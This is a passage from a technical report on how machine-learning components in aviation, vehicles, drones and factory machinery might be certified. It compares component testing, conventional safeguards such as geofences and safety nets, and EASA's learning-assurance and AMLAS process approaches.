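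That gain depends almost entirely on independence, which successive camera images, such as SMIRK's, lack. Suppose a wrong output is followed by another 90 per cent of the time. A detector that errs on one image in 80 would then produce about 29 failures an hour, rather than the calculated one in 100,000 hours. The table shows the error rate that would meet the original limit under each assumption.

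| Wrong outputs in a row that cause a failure | Permitted error rate per image if errors are independent | Permitted error rate if 90 per cent of errors repeat in the next image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 in 10 billion | 3 in a billion |
| 3 | 1 in 1,500 | 3 in a billion |
| 5 | 1 in 80 | 4 in a billion |
| 10 | 1 in 9 | 7 in a billion |

The top figure in the right-hand column is ten times looser than the one next to it only because clustered errors cause fewer separate failures. Apart from this effect, even a ten-image filter hardly helps. The 90 per cent figure is illustrative and real detectors will vary, but a developer who doesn't know the true figure cannot tell how much the filter helps.

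Pai works through a more realistic case, a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, the pilot needs three seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs about 66 metres to stop. The detector must pick up the sign from 85 metres away, which leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to confirm it. In that time the detector processes twelve images.

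A false or missing warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of one in 1,000 flight hours, because pilots are supposed to look out for the signs themselves. A fault tree, which is a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes, allots part of this limit to signs that the learned component misses. After an adjustment for the average of two signs per flight, the component may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. Pai has the software confirm a sign when at least six of the twelve images show one, so the component fails if it misses seven or more. If each image has an independent 10 per cent chance of a miss, the probability of failure is

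Σ (from *i* = 7 to 12) C(12, *i*) × 0.1^*i* × 0.9^(12 − *i*) ≈ 0.00005,

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of twelve. This is a quarter of the limit, and the detector could miss up to 12.4 per cent of images before reaching it. The choice of formula matters. Pai reports that an earlier analysis of the same system used a less exact one and allowed 19 per cent misses with a threshold of five detections. Under Pai's formula, those settings would exceed the limit twofold.

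Pai accepts that images of the same sign are not independent, but argues that developers can still use the formula to set the requirements, though not to verify the finished component, which they must do with realistic sequences of images. The precaution is essential because the 10 per cent figure gives little protection by itself. A detector that recognised nine signs out of ten in every image of them, but never recognised the tenth, whose paint had faded, would have a miss rate of exactly 10 per cent. Yet it would fail at one sign in ten, 500 times the limit.

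The component should therefore be tested over complete approaches to many different signs. To support the limit with 95 per cent confidence, a developer would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure. Pai also calculates that measuring the average miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points takes at least 26,393 independent images, and twelve pictures of one sign do not count as twelve independent images. These numbers are large but feasible for a minor failure, but a limit a hundred times stricter would require a hundred times as many failure-free approaches.

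The example also leaves out false alarms, which is why Pai calls the requirements too optimistic. Raising the threshold from six detections to seven would suppress some false alarms but make missed signs more likely, so a full analysis would have to set the limits for both together.

### Perception has no complete specification

All this arithmetic assumes that engineers can specify what the component should recognise and where. A common objection is that they cannot do so for perception, because no list of requirements captures every appearance of a pedestrian, and a certificate of conformity to an incomplete list may not cover a case in which someone is killed. Completeness matters to regulators. Delseny and colleagues report that by 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration had drawn up three properties that should suffice to certify any product, one of which was that its intended functions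 are correctly and completely defined.

The operating conditions are hard to specify too. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) find that experts can often give the range of a single parameter, such as altitude, but that it is almost impossible to define beforehand how parameters depend on one another when processes like weather are involved. A description may cover every visibility and landing speed an aircraft will encounter and still include combinations that never occur or leave out some that do.

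Their solution derives the operational design domain from recorded data. Each recorded condition gets a bell-shaped score that is 1 at the condition itself and falls towards 0 with distance. For any new condition, the method combines the scores *α*₁, *α*₂ and so on as 1 − (1 − *α*₁)(1 − *α*₂)…, so two neighbours that each score 0.5 give 0.75. The condition lies inside the domain if the combined score reaches a threshold, which the researchers set using held-back records. If a condition known to be outside the domain scores too high, the method shrinks the regions around the nearest records.

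This gives a precise boundary that software can check during operation. It cannot reveal conditions that nobody recorded, and someone still has to choose the parameters. Visibility and altitude are obvious choices, but nobody would think to include a parameter for a pedestrian carrying a mattress.

Agogino and colleagues treat the data as examples of the requirements, much as SMIRK's developers did. They want evidence that the images cover the stated conditions in the right proportions and carry accurate labels. They acknowledge that their test for completeness assumes engineers have already identified every relevant characteristic of the domain. They also acknowledge that developers cannot readily trace requirements through to data for perception, and that the usual performance measures do not readily relate to safety objectives, a gap that Pai later tried to narrow.

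When a component's inputs are a few physical quantities, such as air temperature, airspeed and altitude, developers can easily trace each one to the stated operating conditions. The objection about specification is therefore much weaker against a network that estimates fuel use from six sensors than against one that interprets camera images. The case for certifying the component is stronger for the fuel estimator, although most of the public argument is about networks that interpret images.

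### The same part in another system

A component can also meet its specification but be unsuitable for the system or conditions it is used in. Suppose an airline fits Pai's sign detector to an aircraft that taxis at 35 knots instead of 30. The pilot's reaction and the braking now take up 81 of the 85 metres, which leaves about a fifth of a second. At ten images a second, the detector gets only two images in that time, too few for the six detections it needs, even though the network and its miss rate have not changed. Using the detector to steer an aircraft with no pilot on watch would also invalidate the certificate, because a missed sign would no longer be a minor failure.

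Aviation accepts some complex parts that are reused across products. Delseny and colleagues discuss the example of commercial processors, which are so complicated that engineers treat them partly as black boxes. Authorities gain confidence in them from long and widespread service, a falling rate of reported defects, and tests of the software that runs on them. A processor also has a precisely defined set of instructions, so experience with it in one product provides some evidence of how it will behave in the next. The researchers doubt that this reasoning applies to a learned component, which usually performs one specialised task in surroundings that vary far more.

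They found a closer comparison in the Kalman filter, a statistical method that aircraft use to estimate their position from noisy measurements. Its results depend on empirical data, as a network's do, and authorities certify it under a satellite positioning standard that specifies the type and number of tests in detail. Under the same approach, regulators would need a separate standard for each learned function, such as sign detection or runway recognition. This would be slow, but each standard could specify the context as well as the test.

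The DEEL and NASA groups both answer the objection about context by starting from the system. Delseny and colleagues concentrate on learned subsystems, but they insist that the analysis begin with the aircraft's functions and the consequences of losing them, before engineers consider architecture. Agogino and colleagues add that the component's limits can also change the system. If a detector cannot meet its requirement in fog, engineers may have to remove fog from the system's operating conditions or redesign the system around the weakness, and then revise the safety assessment. After they install the component, they must test again at each level up to the complete system.

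This meets the objection, but it gives up some of the simplicity that made component certification attractive. The certificate is valid only for a stated use, so a maker who changes the taxiing speed has to repeat the analysis even if the supplier has changed nothing. The supplier can still reuse its data and test results, which may account for most of the cost.

Neither group offers a finished standard. Delseny and colleagues consider their list of desirable properties, which includes robustness and explainability, necessary but not sufficient. Agogino and colleagues do not say how much evidence each level of criticality requires, which a certifier would need to know before approving a system. As of 2024, they had not yet applied all their recommendations to a single function, and they proposed trying them on a real, low-criticality aircraft system.

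## Certifying a conventional safeguard around the learned component

Another proposal is to certify a simple conventional part that can overrule the learned component, without closely examining the learned component itself. If engineers can prove that the conventional part stops every dangerous output, the learned component's errors may waste time or money but cannot hurt anyone. The certifier then does not need to work out how millions of parameters produce an output, or whether the training images included enough children. The developer could retrain the network every week without a new approval, because the safety argument would not depend on the network.

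*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a geofence, a boundary that a drone must not cross. Suppose a learned program flies a drone over a quarry to photograph it. A separate device reads the drone's position from satellite navigation and takes over near the boundary. The drone stays over the quarry as long as the device and its position signal work, however badly the program flies. The device's code can be short, so conventional software standards can cover all of it.

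### From learned controller to safe state

Lui Sha, a computer scientist, described this arrangement in 2001 under the name Simplex. The learned controller chooses an action, here a speed and direction. A monitor measures the quantities that determine the danger, which for the fence are position and speed. A switching rule compares these measurements with a limit and, if they cross it, switches control of the drone from the learned controller to a backup. The backup can fly poorly as long as it reaches a safe state, one in which the drone can remain without hurting anyone, such as hovering inside the fence.

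For the fence, the rule could be to switch as soon as

*d* ≤ *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *e*,

where *d* is the measured distance to the fence, *v* the drone's speed towards it, *t* the delay before the backup takes effect, *a* the deceleration it can guarantee, and *e* the largest error in the measured position. At a top speed of 15 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds, a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared and a position error of 3 metres, the backup takes over 28.5 metres from the fence. An assessor can check the formula by hand and test the device at 28 and 29 metres.

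The rule must account for the drone's future motion because a drone has momentum. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024) reproduces unchanged a technical report, TR 5469, that ISO and IEC published in 2024. The report favors an architecture that tolerates failures over efforts that only improve the AI. But it warns that capping a controller's commands is usually not enough for a moving machine, and that the monitor must act while the machine can still reach a safe state. It also notes that if the limits are too tight, the learned controller behaves much like the limiter and adds little benefit.

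The geofence also addresses only one hazard. The drone can still hit a worker inside the quarry, and a certificate for the geofence does not cover that.

### The dependability argument

Safety engineers have long demanded an almost complete understanding of how a critical component behaves. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning, so they argue for safeguards, which they call guards. They would trust the learned parts as little as possible and surround them with layers of simpler systems, some of them conventional and thoroughly assured. They contrast this approach with trying to make the AI itself trustworthy.

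Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, describe a choice between "safe AI" and "safe use of AI". They argue that testing is not enough, because an assessor must also know how a system works, how it fails and why it has the properties safety requires. Nobody yet knows this about a large network, so they treat it as an untrusted black box and check it from outside while it runs. They want governments to encourage or require external monitors, partitions between components and fail-safe mechanisms, particularly in high-risk uses.

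The argument is persuasive where the guard is easier to understand than the component it monitors. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish guards that engineers can assure from guards that contain AI themselves, and they acknowledge that a self-driving car may need the second kind.

### Safety nets for collision avoidance

A conventional safeguard works best when engineers know the right output for every input. Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its planned successor, ACAS X, looks up its advice in a precomputed table. For each combination of positions, speeds and other quantities, the table holds a score for every possible advisory, and the system issues the highest-scoring one. The raw tables fill hundreds of gigabytes. Even a much reduced version for drones needs about 4 gigabytes of memory, while a current flight management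 computer may have half a gigabyte.

A neural network can store such a table in far less space, but it gets some entries wrong, and a wrong advisory could send an aircraft towards the one it should avoid. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) correct those errors with a second, smaller table. The team, from the German Aerospace Center, trained networks on every entry and held none back for testing, because the aim was to memorise a known function rather than to handle new cases. They then ran each network on every entry and saved the inputs it got wrong, with the correct advisories. In operation, a checking program rounds the situation to the nearest entry and looks for that entry among the saved errors. If the entry is there, the program issues the saved advisory. Otherwise it uses the network's output.

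The researchers applied the method to two simplified open-source systems. One gives five kinds of horizontal advisory and uses 40 small networks, and the other gives nine kinds of vertical advisory and uses nine. They compared networks with two to seven hidden layers, 25 to 200 nodes per layer and three types of activation function, and trained each design five times. Three to five layers of about 50 to 100 nodes gave the best balance between the size of the network and the number of errors left to save. The final versions gave these results:

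| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the full table | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Errors saved, approximately | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MB | 1.4 MB |
| Size of the saved errors | 1.5 MB | 221.4 MB |
| Time per advisory on a desktop processor | 20 millionths of a second | 46 millionths of a second |

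Both systems would fit in half a gigabyte, and the time to compute each advisory is negligible because the system needs only one a second. The combined output is correct for every entry whichever network the developer chooses, though a worse network makes the list of saved errors longer. Christensen and colleagues argue that this meets one of the hardest requirements in the European aviation regulator's draft guidance, a numerical bound on how much worse a model may perform on inputs that were not in its training data. The bound is zero here because there are no such inputs.

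The saving in memory is less certain than the guarantee. The 4-gigabyte table belongs to a fuller system and stores scores. The two simplified systems only need the best advisory for each entry, so at one byte per entry a plain list would take about 2 megabytes for the horizontal system and 35 for the vertical one. Both lists are smaller than the safety nets as built, and they need no neural network. Christensen and colleagues estimate that tighter storage would shrink the vertical safety net to about 20 megabytes, but a plain list can be packed more tightly too. The safety net may save memory in the full ACAS X, which has far more entries, but they have not yet shown this. They estimate that one part of the full drone version would have about 1.2 billion entries, compared with 53,792 in the same part of the simplified version.

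The guarantee also applies only to the table entries. In the horizontal system, neighbouring entries are 9 degrees of bearing apart, so rounding to the nearest entry can misplace an aircraft 20,000 feet away by nearly 1,600 feet sideways. With the original tables, interpolating between entries reduces this error. An earlier study by Mathieu Damour and colleagues proved agreement over whole regions instead of single points, but only for fixed speeds and one value of the time to closest approach.

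The method requires a complete and correct table and few enough inputs to check them all. For a network that estimates fuel use from six sensors, twenty steps per sensor give 64 million combinations, which is feasible, but a hundred steps give a trillion. For a camera, there are too many possible images for any computer to check, and nobody has a table of right answers. The safety net guarantees only agreement with the table, so it also reproduces any bad advice the table contains.

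### Safety functions in factories

Industrial automation has relied on safeguards for decades, and IEC 61508, its main standard for safety electronics, deals with them one hazard at a time, defining a safety function as one that achieves or maintains a safe state "in respect of a specific hazardous event". If a robot arm could strike a worker who walks into its cell, the safety function might be to cut the arm's power when anything interrupts a row of light beams across the entrance, so that the arm stops within half a second. The certifier checks that the whole chain, from the light sensor to the switch that cuts the power, reaches the required safety integrity level. At level 2, a function that has to act no more than once a year may fail at most 1 time in 100. If it has to act more often, the limit is one dangerous failure in a million hours.

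Machine designers commonly assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second. If a robot arm takes half a second to stop after a worker crosses the light beams around it, the worker covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the beams must be at least that far from the arm's reach. This calculation hardly depends on the software that plans the arm's movements, which could be a neural network. However, a fast arm with a heavy load takes longer to stop, so the safeguard must also include a conventional limit on speed.

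IEC 61508 contains no usable information on safety functions that contain AI, according to *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, a paper from KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work. The paper describes TR 5469 as a bridge. TR 5469 classifies AI by how a safety system uses it, and the table applies this classification to the robot cell.

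| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, able to make decisions automatically | A network stops the arm when it detects a person |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | A network diagnoses wear in the light sensor |
| B1, B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system but does not run in it | A program proposes code for the stopping function |
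| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | A network plans the arm's movements and affects how often the safeguard must act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network on a separate computer sorts photographs of finished parts |

The scheme also divides the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards fully cover class I. Class II needs additional methods, and nobody yet knows how to reduce the risk of class III enough. At level D the class does not matter, and the AI may keep learning in use. At the other levels, TR 5469 allows only models that have finished learning, and it offers no way to use class III technology.

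The case for certifying only the safeguard depends on the learned component being at level D, but many learned controllers are at level C because they determine how often the safeguard has to act. Suppose the quarry's geofence fails on one intervention in a thousand. If the learned program needs it once a year, the drone escapes about once in a thousand years. If a retrained version flies at the fence ten times a day, the drone escapes three or four times a year, even though the geofence is unchanged. So if the developer retrains the program every week, someone must at least set a limit on how often the geofence has to intervene and check that each new version stays within it.

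TR 5469 sets no requirements. ISO and IEC are preparing a successor in several parts, TS 22440. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, the first part will contain requirements, including some for conventional safety functions that protect people from a system using AI. The committee draft of the third part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples of application, and its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

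European Union law gives manufacturers a reason to keep machine learning out of safety functions. The Machinery Regulation of 2023, as corrected that year, applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers may assess most machines themselves, but they must involve a notified body if a safety component has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and ensures a safety function. If a machine has such a system built in, the outside assessment covers only that system. The notified body can examine the product's type, verify a single unit or approve the manufacturer's full quality assurance system, and the last of these is a form of process certification.

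A robot whose learned software only plans its movements, while light beams and a speed limiter protect people, does not fall into this category. The regulation still requires that a self-evolving control system keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, which a conventional limiter can do. The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Read literally, the term fits a component that keeps learning in use, which TR 5469 excludes from safety functions. Makers could argue about whether the term also includes a network that stopped learning before sale.

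### When the component and its monitor fail together

The arithmetic in favour of safeguards is attractive. Suppose a learned component fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, and a monitor misses one failure in 1,000. If the monitor is no more likely to fail when the component does, a failure gets through once in

1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 hours.

Together, two mediocre parts would fail at a tenth of the rate aviation allows for major failures, which is one in 100,000 hours.

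Now suppose that both parts tend to fail on the same inputs. Fog degrades the images from both the component's camera and the monitor's, and the monitor misses one in ten of the component's failures. The combined rate is then one failure in 10,000 hours, a hundred times worse than before and ten times over the limit. This can happen even if the monitor works very well in most conditions. If a fifth of the component's failures occur in fog, and the monitor misses half of those and almost none of the others, it misses about one in ten overall.

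Engineers cannot assume that a learned component and its monitor fail independently just because different people built them. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers wrote separate versions of the same program. Over a million tests, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that developers cannot validate a claim that two such parts fail independently. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor misses no more than one failure in 1,000, a developer would need about 3,000 real failures of the component, and the monitor would have to catch them all. If the component failed once every 1,000 hours, collecting those failures would take three million hours of operation. Developers can produce failures artificially and much faster, but only the kinds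 they have thought of.

A simple guard can avoid this problem. Rushby and Bev Littlewood showed in 2012 that an assessor can reason about the chance that the guard has any fault. Suppose the evidence justifies 99 per cent confidence that the geofence device is free of faults. The worst case for the remaining 1 per cent is that the device fails whenever the drone's program does. The combined failure rate is then at most 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one failure in 100,000 hours. The calculation requires doubts about the device to be separate from doubts about the program, but it does not require their failures to be independent. Nobody could reasonably be 99 per cent confident that a neural network never errs, so the method favours guards simple enough to prove correct.

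Unnecessary interventions can also cause accidents. If the monitor wrongly takes over once in 100 hours, and one of these takeovers in 1,000 causes an accident, false alarms cause an accident every 100,000 hours. That is ten times the rate from missed failures in the first calculation. False alarms also give people a reason to turn the safeguard off. In 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using as a test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and told investigators that this reduced the potential for erratic behaviour.

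### When there is no simple guard

A light beam can protect a robot cell because the entrance should be empty while the arm is moving. Stopping is the right response to any interruption, so the safeguard doesn't have to distinguish a person from a pallet. A street is never empty, so a safeguard there can't treat every object as a reason to stop. SMIRK's conventional check can prevent some needless braking, but a safeguard that catches missed pedestrians must be able to recognise them, which is the task the developers needed a network for.

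In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the accuracy of learned perception cannot be assured. If so, a guard that relies on it cannot be assured either. They therefore accept that cars need both guards and some of the work to make the AI itself trustworthy. To reduce how much a guard that uses perception must be trusted, they suggest giving it different sensors and methods from those of the main system, adding further layers of defence, and dividing the operating conditions into small domains. Another option is crude emergency braking, in which a radar triggers the brakes for any large object in the car's path without identifying it. But a radar sensitive enough to detect every child would probably also trigger the brakes for harmless objects.

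Other systems have no safe state they can reach quickly. A robot arm can lose power and a car can sometimes pull over, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it lands. A human driver can serve as a car's backup, with a camera to check that they are watching the road, but that safeguard is no longer conventional or simple. A fixed dose limit can protect a patient from the largest errors of a learned insulin pump, but not from a permitted dose that is too much because they skipped lunch. Cutting off the insulin altogether becomes dangerous within hours. A program that reads brain scans is even harder to guard. Its most dangerous output is "no haemorrhage", which is usually correct, and no simple rule can pick out the scans for which it is wrong.

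Developers often propose a novelty detector for such cases, a program that detects when an input differs from the training data and hands over to the backup. It only has to detect that the network is unlikely to give the right answer, without working out that answer itself. According to the National Academies, the detector will never be perfect, because it compares the network's internal representation of a new object with those of familiar ones, and networks learn to represent only what their training task requires. For example, a network that learned to separate vehicles from pedestrians mainly by their wheels could represent a person in a wheelchair much as it represents a vehicle, and the detector would find nothing unusual. Training on more varied data makes such gaps rarer but cannot rule them out.

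A developer can easily check that a temperature is within the range of the training data. For images, TR 5469 describes simple input limits as unlikely to find gaps in that data. It also notes that classifiers often fail silently, giving wrong answers with high confidence. A more sensitive detector raises more false alarms. At ten images a second, one false alarm in 10,000 images means an interruption about every 17 minutes.

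The same weakness affects checks that a vehicle is still within its operational design domain. The National Academies describe a car that may drive itself only on motorways, in daylight and in good weather. Satellite navigation can identify the road fairly reliably, but if the car uses a learned vision system to detect fog, any mistake about fog is also a mistake about whether the car may drive itself.

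A car can make false alarms less disruptive by responding in steps. If its vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies suggest that it slow down and move closer, which may be enough to identify it. This works only when the system detects its own uncertainty, so it would not protect the person in the wheelchair if the network had classified them as a vehicle with high confidence.

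## Certifying the development process

Process certification covers how engineers developed a product, on the theory that disciplined work leaves few dangerous mistakes. It is most attractive where no simple safeguard exists and no realistic amount of testing can show that the product is safe, as with most perception systems that use machine learning. Aviation authorities already approve software largely this way.

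A failure that could destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing, with 95 per cent confidence, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 aircraft flying day and night for 340 years. DO-178C instead lists 71 objectives that developers must meet at the highest assurance level, and 26 at level D, the lowest level with any objectives. For many objectives, someone other than the author of the work must check the result.

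Process certification has a good record in aviation, where accident investigators have rarely, if ever, blamed a fatal airliner crash on software that departed from its requirements. Supporters argue that machine learning changes the list of required activities but not the reasoning behind it. Development records can also reveal causes of error that tests would miss. If a contractor labelled taxiways as runways at two airports, an auditor who samples the labels may notice, but if the test images were mislabelled in the same way, the network's wrong answers would be marked as correct.

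### Learning assurance, step by step

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its version of this approach learning assurance. The W-shaped process for learning assurance came from a project that EASA completed in 2020 with Daedalean, a Swiss developer of flight software, according to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024). EASA set out objectives for each step in the second issue of its concept paper, published in March 2024. The paper defines learning assurance as the planned actions that justify confidence that errors in a learning process "have been identified and corrected", so that the component meets its requirements and handles new and difficult inputs.

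Suppose a company wants approval for a camera system that helps pilots line up with a runway. A neural network marks the runway's four corners in each image, and ordinary code works out whether the aircraft is too high, too low or off to one side. The pilot sees the result on a display and flies the aircraft. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a similar network that locates points on runways.

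**Requirements and operating domain.** The company first gives the authority a plan that covers every later step. It then writes requirements for the network and its supporting code, for instance that all four corners must be within three pixels of their true positions in 98 per cent of images. A table lists the conditions in which this must hold, such as distance, approach angle, visibility and runway surface, and camera properties such as blur from vibration. The network's domain may be narrower than the aircraft's, so the company can exclude heavy rain even though the aircraft flies in it. Further requirements cover the data, including the accuracy of the labels and the origin of each image. The authority can read all of these requirements and the record of their review by experts. If later work produces a new requirement, the company must send it to the engineers who assess the safety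 of the whole system.

**Data management.** The company collects, labels and cleans images, then divides them into three sets: one to train the network, one to choose between versions, and one for the final test. The authority sees the labelling instructions, the results of checks on the labels, and records tracing each image to its source. For safety-related uses, EASA wants the test set to share no data points with the other two. Taken literally, that rule is too weak for video, because two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are different data points but almost the same picture. A company that assigned frames to the sets at random would be testing the network on approaches that were also in its training set. Testing it on airports left out of the training set entirely would be much better.

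Before training starts, the company records the network's design, the learning algorithm, how it will set the initial parameters, and what error levels it will accept. Afterwards, it submits curves showing how the error fell during training, along with results on the second data set. It must also show that the process is reproducible. If five training runs from different random starting points give miss rates between 2.0 and 2.3 per cent, the authority can have some confidence in the method, but if one of the five gives 9 per cent, the company may have been lucky with the version it submitted.

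**Verification of the trained model.** Engineers now run the network on the test set and check each requirement. They add noise to see whether small disturbances move the corners, and they try snow, fog, images from outside the domain and images designed to fool the network. The measured performance goes into the safety assessment. If the result is poor and the company changes the network, it may need a new test set. Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several models on one test set can invalidate its guarantees. Suppose ten versions all have a true miss rate of 5 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. On 1,000 images, the best of the ten will, by luck, have a measured miss rate of about 3.9 per cent on average.

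In the implementation stage, programmers convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer. They document each conversion, the tools they used, and how far the new version's outputs may differ from the original's. A change that affects the network's behaviour, such as removing some of its connections, has to go back through verification. EASA expects existing software standards to cover most of the remaining work, but says graphics processors need their own guidance because their timing is hard to predict.

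**Verification of the running model.** The company repeats the tests on the aircraft's computer, then with the real camera and the neighbouring systems connected. It gives the authority this second set of results and explains any differences from the first. The repeated tests could reveal, for example, that the network takes 120 milliseconds per image instead of the 40 it took on the developers' machine, so the display lags behind the aircraft.

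**Independent checks on data and learning.** Finally, reviewers confirm that the earlier checks were complete. They check whether the stated domain was right, whether the test images cover it, and whether every requirement has been tested and every discrepancy justified. Quality staff, whose degree of independence depends on the assurance level, confirm that the company followed its plan or dealt with any departures. The company must archive the data and every version of the network so that others can reproduce the work. EASA's requirements for explaining the model provide a further check for unintended behaviour.

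EASA also allows companies to use a network that someone else has trained. The company prepares its own test set and can rely on the supplier's documents for many of the training objectives. If the documents are inadequate, the objectives apply in full, which probably rules out a network downloaded from the internet with no record of how it was trained.

### Measuring completeness, generalisation and robustness

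Several of these steps depend on properties that are hard to measure. EASA managed a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical methods. As EASA (2024) reported, Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis studied how well data represent operating conditions, how far performance carries over to new inputs, and how robust models and learning algorithms are. They tried methods on aviation examples and proposed a development pipeline that puts the W-shaped process into practice.

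The project found no general measure of completeness. Drawing on the project's results, EASA's concept paper concludes that developers must assess each case separately, with several methods and, in most cases, extensive expert judgement. One method divides the operating domain into cells and counts the images in each. For the runway detector, the company might use ten bands of distance, ten of sideways offset, five approach angles, six times of day, five levels of visibility and four runway surfaces, which makes 60,000 cells. Half a million images would average about eight per cell but could still leave thousands of cells empty.

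EASA's final checks call for performance results that cover "all pairs of ODD parameters", where ODD stands for operational design domain. If this means every pair of values, the runway detector has only 649 pairs, and a few hundred images could cover them. This is far more practical, but a failure that occurs only when low sun, a wet runway and a large sideways offset combine could go untested. Neither count includes features that nobody listed, and EASA acknowledges that developers cannot list every possible background in an image.

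Other methods that MLEAP examined compare data sets with each other or look for gaps in a simplified map of the data. One measures how complex the images are to find regions where the data set probably has too few examples. These methods can direct an expert's attention to a weakness, but an empty area on the map might be either a dangerous gap or a combination of conditions that never occurs.

Generalisation is a model's ability to perform on new inputs as well as it did in development. EASA wants developers to put a number on the possible difference. One formula in the concept paper limits the gap to

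√{[*d* ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)]/*n*},

where *n* is the number of training examples, *δ* is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong, and *d* measures how many different patterns this type of model can fit. For a large network, *d* can easily be a million. With a million training images, the formula then allows the error rate in service to be 83 percentage points higher than in training, which is useless. Reducing the limit to one point would take about 124 billion images. EASA recognises that such limits are often too loose for neural networks unless developers have an unreasonable amount of data.

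A separate test set gives a much tighter limit because the calculation no longer depends on the network's complexity. About 15,000 independent images are enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true error rate is no more than one percentage point above the measured one. Both calculations assume that images in service come from the same distribution as those in development, so neither limit applies in Nepal if the company photographed only European airports.

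Robustness has a similar problem of scale. Formal verification could show that, in one particular image, no change in brightness of up to 5 per cent moves the corners by more than two pixels, but each new image needs its own proof. EASA considers formal methods promising but describes them as limited, in current research, to such local evaluations. Christensen and colleagues point out that testing cannot make up for this limitation either.

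These results give developers a list of objectives and considerable freedom in how to meet them. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, note that EASA has not specified which tools or methods to use. They had to devise their own procedure even for defining the operating domain and deriving the component's domain from it. This freedom is useful while methods are changing quickly, but it also lets two companies meet the same objective with evidence of very different strength.

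### Where the rules stand

None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA said it would limit how critical such systems may be at first and would not allow them to learn during operation. Developers could still retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change.

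The public comment period closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on 10 September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, which EASA had planned for 2026, is meant to connect the general requirements to the existing rules for each part of aviation.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (programs that reason with explicit rules) and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. The first issue of ED-324 excludes reinforcement learning, so EASA's guidance is expanding faster than the standard that should help companies comply with it.

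Until final rules apply, EASA can use the second issue of the concept paper to set conditions for individual projects. EASA will at first apply the same level C ceiling as ED-324. For unsupervised learning, which uses training data without labels, it will accept only level D.

### AMLAS: the same steps as an argument

In 2021, Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS, the method that SMIRK's developers used for their safety case. Its six stages (scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment) are similar to EASA's steps. The main difference is that developers using AMLAS put the evidence from each stage into a template for one part of a safety case.

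For the runway detector, the data stage would begin with the claim that the images are good enough to train a network that meets its safety requirements. The developers would have to argue that the images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and explain why these data requirements follow from the safety requirements. A list of objectives may let a company submit only a count of images per cell, but AMLAS requires it to explain why those cells, and that many images, are enough. If the explanation is poor, an assessor can see where the argument fails.

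The people who train the model must not have access to the data used for final verification. Developers must also keep a log of wrong outputs and consider how each might affect safety.

SMIRK's developers conscientiously completed every stage of AMLAS and published the results, yet their development images contained no children. However, outsiders know about this gap only because the developers recorded what was in each data set.

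### Does a good process make a safe product?

A careful process can produce a bad model. Suppose the runway company meets every objective with images from 40 airports, none of which has a broad, freshly painted taxiway beside a faded runway. At a 41st airport that does, the network marks the taxiway as the runway. The labels were accurate, the test set was independent, and the reviewers gave every required signature. The company followed its plan, which did not mention taxiways, so an auditor would find nothing wrong.

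Conventional software has similar failures. In 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 suddenly pitched up after leaving Perth because certified software had started using data from a sensor it had rejected as faulty years before. The crew recovered and nobody was hurt. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a wrong reading from one sensor. That software largely did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were dangerous, and checking the code against them could not correct them.

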